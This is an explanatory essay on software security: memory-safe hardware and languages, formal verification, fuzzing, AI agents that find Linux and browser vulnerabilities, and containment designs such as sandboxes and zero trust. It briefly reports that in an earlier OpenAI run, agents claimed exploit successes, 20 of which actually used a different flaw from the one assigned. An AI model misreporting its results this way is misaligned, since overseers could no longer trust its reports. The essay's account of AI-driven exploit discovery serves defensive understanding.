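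CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, checks memory accesses in hardware. An ordinary pointer is only a number that gives a location in memory. CHERI replaces it with a *capability*, which also records the limits of the memory it may reach and what the program may do there. A separate bit marks the capability as genuine, and the processor clears that bit if a program tries to forge one. Engineers could keep a decoder written in C and recompile it for CHERI, usually with small changes. The decoder's capability covers 65,536 bytes, so the processor blocks any write beyond them. Capabilities take up twice as much memory as ordinary 64-bit pointers, and few products yet have processors that support them.

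Memory tagging is easier to add to existing software but gives a weaker guarantee. The processor gives each piece of memory a tag, which in Arm's version has 16 possible values, and allows a write only if the pointer has the same tag. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a system introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. Neighbouring pieces of memory get different tags, so if a write runs off the end of one piece, the tags don't match and the phone stops the program. Apple uses tags only for smaller pieces, and protects larger ones through controls on whole 16-kilobyte pages. The decoder's 65,536 bytes fill exactly four pages, so on an iPhone the page controls would probably have to stop this write.

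Tags work only if attackers can't learn or guess them. An attacker who can write to a distant piece of memory, instead of running off the end of a nearby one, has roughly a one in 16 chance of hitting a matching tag. Apple points out that researchers found ways to learn the tags on Google's Pixel phones. Tags also don't stop an overflow within a single piece of memory, because the whole piece has the same tag.

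Apple's in-house attackers tried to break the system from 2020 to 2025 and could not rebuild any of the earlier real-world exploits they tried against it. But in May 2026, the security company Calif announced an exploit, built with AI help, that it said worked against a Mac's kernel with the protection switched on.

### Rust in Android

Google's Android team has published the most detailed field evidence on memory safety. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, as Google wrote more of its new code in Rust. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that these flaws made up less than 20 per cent of all Android vulnerabilities in 2025 for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70 per cent.

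Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical rate for C and C++ is close to 1,000 per million, about 5,000 times as high, although Vander Stoep claims only that the reduction is "more than 1000x".

The one flaw was in unsafe Rust code in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder. Like the decoder in the photograph service, CrabbyAVIF wrote past the end of a buffer. Google fixed the flaw before release. Even without the fix, Android's memory allocator, the program that hands out memory, would have prevented an exploit on phones that use it, because it surrounds large buffers with memory pages that no program can access.

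Chance can't explain a gap this big, even though the sample contains only one flaw. If flaws turn up at random, finding one in 5 million lines is consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million lines. That is still about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

The two rates may not be directly comparable. People have been finding flaws in the C and C++ code for many years, while most of the Rust code is fairly new. Google's 2022 figure for C and C++, more than one flaw per thousand lines, was for "many" components, such as those that handle media, and these may be worse than average. But these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if the Rust code had received only a tenth of the scrutiny and the C and C++ rate were three times too high, the gap would still be more than 150 to one.

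The fall from 223 vulnerabilities to fewer than 50 is weaker evidence for Rust, because Google changed other things in those years, including its memory allocator, and had no parallel version of Android without Rust for comparison. The counts also leave out flaws that only attackers know about. And they don't measure whether attackers broke into fewer phones, since an attacker with one good exploit doesn't need others.

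Memory-safe languages still allow many other kinds of flaw. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a library written in Java, which is memory-safe. Writing the front end in Rust would not stop it from showing a stranger's picture to someone who changes a number in a web address.

### Flaws beneath and around the proof

Some of the worst surprises for verified and memory-safe software have come from the hardware. Modern processors save time by *speculative execution*, in which they run a program's predicted next steps early and discard the results if the prediction was wrong. In January 2018 researchers published two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, which showed that the discarded work leaves traces.

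Suppose a program checks that a position is inside a table before reading from it. In one form of Spectre, the attacker supplies many valid positions so that the processor learns to predict that the check will succeed. The attacker then supplies a position far outside the table. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the forbidden byte and uses it to choose some other data to load into its *cache*, a small, fast store. The check then fails and the processor throws away the result, but the chosen data stays in the cache. The attacker works out the byte by measuring which data now loads quickly. Rust's safety depends on checks of this kind. They stop the program from using the forbidden byte, but the processor can still read it before the check finishes.

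Meltdown was a more direct attack. On most Intel processors of the time, an ordinary program could speculatively read the kernel's memory before the processor enforced the rule against it. Operating systems dealt with this by hiding most of the kernel's memory from ordinary programs. Spectre has been harder to fix. Apple wrote in 2025 that general defences against the form of Spectre described above take too much processing time for consumer systems, and that its own measure limits what an attacker can reach through the leaks.

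Neither attack contradicts the seL4 theorems, because both leak information through timing, which the confidentiality proof leaves out, without changing any data. Rowhammer does change data. A flipped bit can put the kernel in a state that none of its own instructions could have produced, and the invariants may no longer be true.

A proof can allow for faulty hardware, but, as with threat modelling, only for faults that someone has thought of. Dullien's proof about the password program allowed for a flipped bit. Klein and colleagues describe how they could adjust their hardware model to include an interrupt controller that had misbehaved on one of their boards, but they knew about that fault because they had already seen it.

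Other flaws occur where verified code meets ordinary code. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) read the code of three systems that run across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. They also tested the systems, and found 16 bugs in total. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and its users. Three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. One bug let a user insert extra commands into a request, and another made a tool report success after the program that checks the proof had crashed. They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered.

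Compilers allow a fairer comparison, because a verified compiler does the same job as an ordinary one. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program should. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and several other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers over three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and produced wrong code for another.

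CompCert's wrong-code errors were in its front end, which the proof did not cover at the time. Csmith also revealed that CompCert's description of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number. After the developers fixed these problems, Csmith found no more wrong code in about six years of processor time. It found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler, where the program is rearranged to run faster, but none in those stages of CompCert.

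Supporters of verification reply that nearly all these flaws were outside the verified part, and the evidence supports them. The proofs provided the guarantees claimed for them, and they also made it easier to decide where to test. Fonseca's team built a tool that focuses on the edges of verified code and could detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

But attackers can target the parts of a system that the proof doesn't cover. A verified kernel won't protect the photograph service if the easiest attack is through the front end. The three specification bugs are a different problem, because the proofs covered the code but established the wrong property.

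### The cost of proof and rewriting

Klein and colleagues spent 2.2 person-years developing seL4 and 20.5 on the correctness proof, including 9 on tools and methods that others can reuse. The total came to $362 per line of code, and they estimate that a second kernel built the same way would cost $127 per line. The industry's rule of thumb for a high level of conventional certification was $1,000 per line, so proof was the cheaper option for software that needs such certification.

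Most software gets far less scrutiny than that. At $127 per line, a verified kernel of 30 million lines would cost $3.8 billion, and probably more, because large programs have more interactions to reason about.

Changing a verified kernel also takes a lot of work. One new kernel operation took a day to write, and updating the proof took up to a week. Another change altered less than 5 per cent of the code but broke invariants throughout the kernel, and proving everything again took about a person-year. Engineers could not keep re-proving a photograph service that changes every day, except perhaps for its permission check.

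Memory-safe languages require much less work, because the compiler does most of the checking. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25 per cent less time in code review than C++ changes, and that Google rolls back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. These figures come from one company and don't include the time programmers spent learning Rust.

Rewriting old code costs more, and the new version may have faults of its own. But a company does not have to rewrite everything, because the vast majority of vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, according to the security firm ThreatDown's summary of Google's findings. The photograph service's team could therefore write new code in Rust, replace the decoder because it handles files from strangers, and leave most of the rest alone. Google has similarly replaced the code in its Chromium browser that reads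 PNG images, web fonts and a common data format.

AI might make proofs easier to produce. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a forum post, discusses how philanthropists might pay for large-scale AI-assisted verification to protect existing software from AI-assisted attacks. Writing proofs suits language models quite well, because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof however convincing it looks.

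The evidence so far comes from much smaller problems. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44 per cent in Verus (which checks Rust programs) and 27 per cent in Lean (a general-purpose proof language). Most of the programs were short and self-contained, whereas the main effort with seL4 was finding invariants that hold across the whole kernel. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that AI has reduced the work needed for a proof on that scale.

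The models also started with a specification that someone else had written. However easy proofs become to produce, someone at the photograph service will still have to write down what privacy means, and notice that a picture file may reveal where its owner lives.

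## Searching for flaws before attackers find them

Nobody will prove most of today's software correct or rewrite it in a safer language any time soon. The Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines of code, about 4,000 times as many as seL4. Developers can still attack their own software and fix the flaws they find.

People who search for flaws don't have to foresee them, unlike people who write a threat model or a specification. An engineer who feeds a million damaged pictures to the photograph service's decoder has to recognise a failure, but doesn't have to predict its cause.

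Anderson complained in 1972 that a team can repair only the holes it happens to find. The value of a search therefore depends on how many flaws it finds that attackers would otherwise have found and used.

### Fuzzing the image decoder

*Fuzzing* tests a program automatically by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs and watching for faults. Barton Miller and his colleagues introduced it in 1990. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) attributes its popularity to its simplicity and its record of finding real vulnerabilities. Most modern fuzzers are *coverage-guided*, meaning they track which parts of the program each input reaches.

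To fuzz the decoder, an engineer writes a *harness*, a short program that passes files straight to it, and collects a few small, valid pictures as *seeds*. The fuzzer then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a file from the collection, which at first contains only the seeds.
2. Mutate a copy by flipping bits, deleting or repeating a stretch, or inserting numbers that often cause trouble, such as 0 and 65,536.
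3. Run the decoder on the new file. A fast harness allows more than a thousand runs a second.
4. Check which branches of the code ran, using counters that the compiler added. If the file reached a new branch, such as the code for transparent backgrounds, add it to the collection. Otherwise discard it.
5. If the decoder crashes or a detector reports a fault, save the file for an engineer.

A fuzzer needs far fewer attempts if it keeps the files that reach new code. Suppose a decoder rejects any file that doesn't begin with four particular bytes, and checks them one at a time. Guessing all four together takes 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, attempts on average. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps a file as soon as its first byte is right, because the decoder then runs the code that checks the second. It needs about 256 guesses per byte, or 4 × 256 = 1,024 in total. If it must also pick the right position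 in a 1,000-byte file by chance, it needs about a million. In 2014 Michał Zalewski, who wrote the fuzzer AFL, ran it on a JPEG decoder, starting from a file that contained only the word "hello", and AFL eventually produced valid pictures.

The detector is usually a *sanitizer*, code that the compiler adds to the test version of a program to check for errors. A write just past the end of reserved memory often has no visible effect, so a fuzzer that watched only for crashes would miss it. AddressSanitizer, a widely used example, puts forbidden zones around each piece of reserved memory and stops the program when it accesses one.

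The decoder's unchecked multiplication runs for every picture, so coverage doesn't show when a file is close to making it wrap round. A fuzzer would probably still find this flaw quickly. If the fuzzer inserts 65,536 as both width and height, the picture needs exactly 2³² bytes, which wraps round to zero. The decoder then reserves no memory, and the sanitizer reports the first byte the decoder writes.

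### The rising price of the next flaw

Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for open-source software, since 2016. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues report in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) that the service has helped developers find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs. By January 2025 it had fuzzed 1,288 projects, typically for about ten minutes a day.

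An analysis of about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects shows that OSS-Fuzz finds many bugs soon after a project joins, because bugs have built up for years. Later sessions still find some, partly because programmers keep adding new ones. An earlier study cited in the analysis traced 77 per cent of the bugs that fuzzing found to recent changes in the code.

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how much more computing power it takes to find more flaws. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same flaws again, but finding each additional flaw in the same time required multiplying the number of machines, perhaps by two. They estimated the effect of adding machines by taking records of ordinary runs and dividing the times, as if the fuzzer had been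 faster. This assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly, so in practice more machines would be needed.

To see why this happens, suppose the decoder has four flaws, and a random input triggers them with these chances:

| Chance per input | Average wait at 1,000 inputs a second |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 second |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 17 minutes |

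Ten times as many machines would cut every wait to a tenth, but in a fixed time they would typically find only one more flaw. More generally, if an input triggers flaw *i* with probability pᵢ, the expected number of flaws found after n independent inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

When the flaws are spread evenly over powers of ten, as in the table, S(n) grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Böhme and Falk saw this pattern in most of their programs. In *Fuzzing*, a summary of their paper, Reid (2020) repeats their comparison with collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to find and each new one takes longer.

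This favors a defender who has already searched hard. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million and finds five critical bugs. After Google fixes them, an attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would find at most five more.

The attacker may have a better method, though. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate of discovery as falling over time by a power law, with a smaller exponent α for more creative searchers. With an α of 2, the rate after 100 months is a ten-thousandth of the rate in the first month, while with an α of 0.5 it is a tenth. In the model, simple fuzzers find almost nothing after a few months, but more creative searchers still find flaws ten years later. The parameters are assumptions, but the model shows why a new kind of searcher can matter more than a faster one.

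### Red teams and bug bounties

A red team might try to see one user's private photographs by any means its contract allows, including calling the help desk. Its members can combine weaknesses that each look harmless, and they will notice if a stranger's picture appears, even when nothing crashes. But skilled people are expensive and usually have only a few weeks. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, a study of how teams search for vulnerabilities, found evidence that teams do better when they survey many targets before studying any one in depth.

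In a *bug bounty*, a company pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities to it privately. This attracts people with very different skills, and the company pays only for results. But it has little control over where they look, and someone has to read every report. Prices give a rough idea of how hard a flaw is to find. The hacking contest Pwn2Own has historically paid $20,000 for an exploit that takes full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary account, and TyphoonPWN, another contest, has paid $70,000.

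### AI models that read code

AI models can read code as a person does, and companies can run thousands of copies at once. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an *agent*, a language model that uses tools and works through many steps. The agent studies a program's code, writes a threat model, looks for flaws without relying on fuzzing, and runs the program to test whether suspected flaws are real.

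DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, gave a rare measure of what such systems miss. A company searching its own software has no complete list of flaws to check the results against, but the challenge's organisers planted known flaws in real open-source programs. They asked seven finalists' systems to find and patch these flaws without human help. Together the systems found 54 of them, more than three-quarters of the total, and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the systems may miss a larger share of natural flaws.

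In 2024 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the affected code appeared in an official release. Google's researchers then fuzzed the same code for 150 hours of processor time without finding the flaw. The existing fuzzing set-ups had missed it partly because they did not include the affected feature. By August 2025 Google had announced 20 vulnerabilities found by Big Sleep. An expert reviewed each one before Google reported it.

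In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Many were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, whose developers have since fixed it. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating for 89 per cent of them. Because Anthropic chose and paid the contractors, their agreement is weaker evidence than the developers' fixes.

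The age of the flaws suggests that the model did more than repeat old searches faster. According to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini similarly used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to find several flaws in the Linux kernel that attackers could exploit remotely. He had never found such a flaw before.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

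In October 2026, OpenAI ran the largest search so far, which it reported on 4 November. The search looked mainly for *local privilege-escalation* flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it but don't by themselves let anyone in from the internet. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* identifies the AI model used in the search as GPT-6 Cyber.

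The Polish account in Spider's Web's *AI zrobiła audyt Linuksa. Znalazła 948 dziur* (2026) gives the cost of each main stage.

| Stage | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choose code that ordinary users can reach | 2.8 million lines, about 7 per cent of the kernel | $3,426 |
| Read it for flaws | 2,308 possible flaws | $316,549 |
| Try to trigger each flaw | 1,724 reproduced | $73,330 |
| Write exploits | 1,169 that take full control and 291 that leak information | $775,929 |

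Many exploits used the same flaws. OpenAI counted 948 distinct privilege-escalation flaws, about one for every 3,000 lines searched. The whole run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per flaw. Contest prizes are far higher, although no contest would buy 948 exploits at those prices.

At the third stage, agents ran test programs on an isolated copy of Linux with a sanitizer and failed to reproduce 584 of the possible flaws. OpenAI attributes 3.1 per cent of these failures, about 18, to mistaken analysis by the model. Other possible flaws required special privileges or conditions that were hard to set up in the time allowed. The share of false alarms among the original 2,308 could therefore range from about 1 to 25 per cent, depending on how many of the other 566 were real.

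The exploits were a stricter test because the target machines had the normal protections of a desktop Linux system switched on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes an earlier run in which agents reported 200 successes, but people checking the results found that 20 had gained control through a different unknown flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI then added an independent check that each exploit used the right flaw. Its researchers also review each exploit and patch before sending a report.

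OpenAI did not publish technical details of the new exploitation techniques, and TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* says OpenAI's post reads like guerrilla marketing. But there is some outside evidence that the flaws are real. When the analysis finished, Linux developers had already fixed 61 of the 948 flaws and were preparing patches for 43, while another 299 were under public discussion. Public discussion doesn't prove that a flaw is exploitable, but it would be surprising if so many were imaginary. In a separate search of the Firefox browser, the model found 81 high-severity vulnerabilities, and ITPro reports that Mozilla has since patched them.

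### Flaws that no detector recognises

*STADS* (2018) separates the fuzzer, which generates and runs inputs, from the analysis that recognises a fault. Running more inputs won't reveal a fault that the analysis can't recognise. The resizer that preserves a user's home address would process a billion inputs without touching forbidden memory, so a check for memory errors would miss the leak. Log4Shell was similar, since Log4j performed the lookup as designed.

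Engineers can write more detectors. They might add a rule that no resized picture contains a location, or run two decoders on the same file and investigate any difference. But somebody has to think of the rule, and two decoders can share a mistake. AI models may help more, because they can compare code with what its users would probably want. But a model's report is much harder to check than a sanitizer's. OpenAI could confirm most of its findings automatically because memory faults and full control of a machine are easy to recognise. If a model flagged the preserved location, a person would have to decide whether it was a flaw.

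### How little a clean result proves

A fuzzer also can't find a fault in code it never runs. Shirai and colleagues show a coverage report for Avahi, a program that finds devices on a local network, in which fuzzing had run 2,335 of 3,046 lines and so would have missed any fault in the other 711. The lines that did run may still contain undetected faults, because some faults appear only for particular values, as the one in the decoder's multiplication does.

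Suppose a fuzzer runs the decoder on 1,000 inputs a second for 300 hours, or 1.08 billion inputs in all, and finds no failures. If the inputs were independent, the team could be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a failure per input was below about one in 360 million. At a million uploads a day, that would mean no more than about one failure a year, if users' pictures resembled the fuzzer's. The estimate doesn't apply to files chosen by an attacker.

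Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting how many fish appear in both. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that this method doesn't carry over to fuzzing, partly because the fuzzer builds each input from earlier successes, so the inputs are not independent, and partly because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability. The paper concludes that fuzzing is useful for finding vulnerabilities but gives little or no evidence about those that remain.

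Searching again with a different model can reveal how much an earlier search missed. According to Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026), OpenAI's October run found more than five times as many privilege-escalation flaws as a July run with an older model, even though Linux developers had spent the intervening three months strengthening the code. The July run must therefore have found fewer than 190. The two runs may have differed in budget or scope, but the July list was far from complete.

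### Who fixes what the searchers find

A report protects nobody until someone understands it, fixes the code and gets the fix to users. Much of this work falls on maintainers who did not request it, many of them volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying bounties in January 2026 after receiving a flood of worthless AI-written reports. Good reports also take time to handle. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, suspended its awards while it worked out how to handle the growing volume, according to SoylentNews' *Linux cryptographic code flaw offers fast route to root*.

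TechSpot (2026) reports that Linux developers used to fix about 500 listed vulnerabilities in each version of the kernel and now fix nearly 2,000. Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History* counts 19,671 changes in the period for submitting new work to version 7.4, compared with the usual 13,000 to 14,000 or fewer, and describes maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". AI may not be the only reason for the increase in changes. Rudra's *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge* (2026) notes that people expect 7.4 to receive long-term support, which gives them a reason to get their changes in.

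Companies that search on this scale can take on more of the work themselves. OpenAI's agents wrote a patch for each of the 948 flaws, and the company sent the most serious ones first, as the Linux community had suggested. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme for repairing open-source software in which a system removes duplicates and likely false alarms before security engineers confirm the rest by hand. But Spider's Web reports that the model's early patches sometimes changed more code than necessary, risked slowing the kernel down or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers still have to decide whether to accept each patch, and they are responsible for the code afterwards.

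There are early signs that at least one group is keeping up with reports of flaws. On 8 November 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, passed on a claim that fixes were arriving faster than new reports in BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users. The claim came from BPF's maintainer, and Torvalds said it "sounds lovely if true". He thought most other parts of the kernel had not reached that point. Linux Stans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* points out that the announcement gave no counts, and suggests that BPF may be ahead because its developers started using AI to review new code before others did.

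Even after maintainers accept a fix, users remain exposed until they install it. OpenAI warned that, for the near and medium term, companies should assume a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on an out-of-date machine can take full control of the machine. OpenAI recommends sandboxes and other layers of protection to limit the damage.

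## Layered defences and designs that assume a breach

Patches often arrive too late to prevent the first attacks. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, investigates break-ins for its clients. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of its latest findings, estimates that attackers now begin exploiting a vulnerability an average of seven days before a patch is available. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could skew that average, so exploitation may typically begin later.

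If some attack is going to succeed whatever the team does, the team can still decide in advance how much the attacker will be able to reach and how soon somebody will notice. Whereas the approaches described so far mostly reduce the number of attacks that succeed, this approach, called containment, limits what an attacker gains from a successful attack, including one that nobody has thought of.

### Giving ground to gain time

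*Defence in depth* began as a military idea. A commander who defends in depth holds the front line lightly and prepares more positions behind it, so that there are still troops to fight if the front breaks. As the attackers advance, they slow down, stretch their supply lines and expose their flanks, which gives the defenders time to counter-attack. At Kursk in 1943, the Soviet army let the German offensive wear itself out against one prepared line after another before striking back.

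Nuclear engineers took up the idea in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017). In a typical water-cooled reactor, radioactive material has to get through four barriers to reach the public: the fuel pellets, the metal cladding around them, the sealed cooling system and the containment structure. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explains that barriers alone are not enough, because they need protection themselves. It describes five levels of defence, which have rough counterparts in the photograph service.

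| Level | Aim in a nuclear plant | Rough counterpart in the photograph service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Write the decoder in a memory-safe language |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Limit the time and memory spent on each picture, and raise an alarm when one exceeds them |
| 3 | Control accidents that the designers planned for | Keep a captured decoder away from other pictures |
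| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Stop uploads, cancel keys and rebuild machines |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a large release of radioactive material | Warn the users whose pictures have leaked |

The fourth level matters most for unforeseen failures. Designers build the third level's safety systems around a list of accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe. The fourth covers conditions worse than any on the list, in which staff may use whatever works. The IAEA's example is cooling the reactor with any available source of fresh water. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, plants also adopted emergency procedures organised by symptom. Operators can respond to a falling water level, for instance, without first working out which fault caused it.

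By the early 2000s the US National Security Agency was recommending defence in depth for computer networks. In computing, the phrase has meant redundant barriers, such as two scanners that each check a file for known attacks. It has also meant successive stages, in which defenders try to prevent an attack, detect it if prevention fails, limit the damage and then recover.

Two scanners that recognise known malicious pictures will probably both miss a new one. If the decoder then tries to contact an outside server, an alarm may still reveal the attack, and the team can rebuild the machine. Similarly, *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* explains that physical barriers at nuclear sites serve to detect or delay an intruder, so they need guards who respond.

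### The Swiss cheese model

The British psychologist James Reason, who studied accidents in complex organisations, gave layered defence its best-known image. He compared each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese, with the holes as its weaknesses. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice is solid at that point, but an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up.

Reason distinguished two causes of holes. *Active failures* are mistakes and rule violations by the people operating the system, such as an engineer who switches off an alarm. *Latent conditions* are weaknesses that designers and managers introduced earlier, sometimes years before the accident. The holes also open, close and move as people change the system.

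Log4Shell fits this model well. The flaw in Log4j was a latent condition for eight years, and many companies added a second hole by letting the machines that kept their logs connect to any internet server. A company that blocked those connections would have stopped the usual form of the attack, even if no one there knew about JNDI.

The model describes attacks less well than accidents. In an accident the holes line up by chance, but an attacker looks for a way through the slices and may cut a new hole, as Jia Tan did in XZ. People using the model may also multiply the layers' failure rates, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. In that case, three layers that each stop 90 per cent of attacks would together let through one in a thousand.

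### After the decoder falls

Suppose an attacker has taken over the photograph service's decoder, using a technique nobody on the team has heard of. In a careless design, the decoder runs as part of the front end, so the attacker can find the database password in memory, copy all 500 million pictures the service stores, edit the logs and install a program that will let them back in after the team fixes the flaw.

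The team could have made this much harder with a *sandbox*, an enclosure that limits what a program can reach, even when an attacker has taken the program over. The decoder would run as a separate process with its own memory, receive one picture, return a grid of pixels and shut down. A program normally needs the kernel to open a file or a network connection. The team would set the kernel to refuse nearly every such request from the decoder, so an attacker who took it over could read only the picture they had sent.

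Attackers can still return a malformed grid and hope that the resizer mishandles it. They can also attack the kernel through the few requests it still accepts, although a strict sandbox would block access to many of the flaws that OpenAI found in Linux.

The team should therefore plan for the sandbox to fail as well, by giving each part only the access its task needs. This is called *least privilege*. The machines that resize new uploads do not need old ones, so the team gives them no access to the archive. If 20 machines share a million uploads a day, an attacker who breaks out of the sandbox on one machine sees about 50,000 new pictures a day.

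This limit works only if the machines have separate *credentials*, the passwords and keys they use to identify themselves. If the whole service shares one database password, an attacker who finds it on an image machine can open the archive with it. The team gives each image machine its own key, which expires after an hour and opens only that machine's queue of uploads, not the archive. An attacker who copies the key can use it until it expires.

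*Network segmentation* divides a network into zones and blocks all traffic between them that the team has not specifically allowed. The image machines can collect uploads and deliver resized pictures, but they cannot contact the database server or the internet, so the attacker can't download more tools or send pictures directly to their own computer. A patient attacker could still use the permitted route by hiding a stolen picture in the pixels of a resized copy of their own picture, then downloading that copy from the website like any other user.

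Each machine immediately sends its logs to a separate server where entries can be added but not changed or deleted. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes intruders who clear logs and disguise their changes to files. It recommends forwarding logs this way and raising an alarm if a machine unexpectedly stops sending them. The decoder is easy to monitor because it does so little. Decoding a legitimate picture shouldn't require a network connection, so a request for one can raise an alarm. But an attacker who stays within the decoder's normal behaviour won't trigger it.

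Finally, the team erases the image machines every night and rebuilds them from a master copy that those machines cannot change. This removes anything the attacker has installed, even if nobody has noticed it. Rebuilding also restores the flaw in the decoder unless somebody has fixed it, so the attacker can upload the same file the next morning. But they have to break in again each day, and each attempt gives the team another chance to notice. If the master copy contains a backdoor like the one in XZ, every rebuild reinstalls it.

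With these controls, an attacker who captures one machine can see only the pictures that pass through it while they are there. At 50,000 pictures a day, that is about 700,000 in 14 days. In the careless design, the attacker could start copying all 500 million on the first day.

### Why the team does not need to know the exploit

These controls restrict what the decoder can do after it processes a malicious picture, but do not detect the picture itself. The exploit lets the attacker choose the decoder's requests without changing which ones the kernel allows. The kernel therefore refuses a network connection whether the request comes from the decoder's normal code, code the attacker has added, or a weird machine made out of the decoder's own instructions.

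This reasoning assumes that the part that enforces the rule works, that the attacker does not control it, and that there is no way to get the data without going through it. Spectre broke the last assumption by leaking data through timing.

Some parts also need more access than the decoder does. When users ask for their old pictures, some program has to be able to fetch any picture in the archive, and an attacker who takes control of that program can fetch them all. The team can move the fetching and the permission check into a small separate program, which it might be able to verify, but some program will still need access to every picture.

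### Site Isolation in Chrome

Google has tried this approach on a very large scale in its Chrome browser. Chrome draws web pages in sandboxed *renderer* processes that cannot freely open the user's files. But pages from different websites used to share these processes, so a malicious page that took over its renderer might have read a bank statement open in another tab, even though the sandbox was working.

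*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google gave each website its own renderer process. A more trusted browser process decides which cookies and other data each renderer can have. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* assumes that the attacker can already run any code inside the sandbox. In a talk on the design, Oskov (2019) warned that a compromised renderer can send false information, so the browser process must always independently check whether a renderer is entitled to a site's data.

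Google had begun work on Site Isolation before Spectre became public in January 2018. Spectre allowed a web page to read any memory in its own process, even if the browser had no bugs. Site Isolation helped because it kept other websites' data out of that process. Google turned it on for all sites in Chrome 67 on desktop later that year, and then in Chrome 77 on Android for sites that users log in to.

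This is good evidence that containment can help against a kind of attack its designers did not originally have in mind. It doesn't show how many attacks the change has stopped, since attackers rarely report their failures. Google also had to fix ways around the boundary in several browser features, including one that handles payments, according to PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code*. And the design treats google.com and mail.google.com as one site, so it does not guarantee that they will be kept apart. The helicopter trial was smaller but tested containment more directly.

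### Zero trust

Many company networks work like an airport, where passengers go through one security checkpoint and then count as safe. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison in guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An attacker who gets inside such a network can move from machine to machine with little to stop them.

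Designers of *zero trust* systems assume that an attacker is already on the network, so being inside it gives no advantage. Each request to use a resource goes through a checkpoint close to that resource, and a program called a *policy engine* decides whether to allow it. The decision can depend on who is asking, whether their device has the latest security updates, and whether the request fits their usual behaviour. Permission covers one session with one resource. If a support worker at the photograph service opens a reported picture, the same permission does not let them, or a thief who has stolen their password, into the database.

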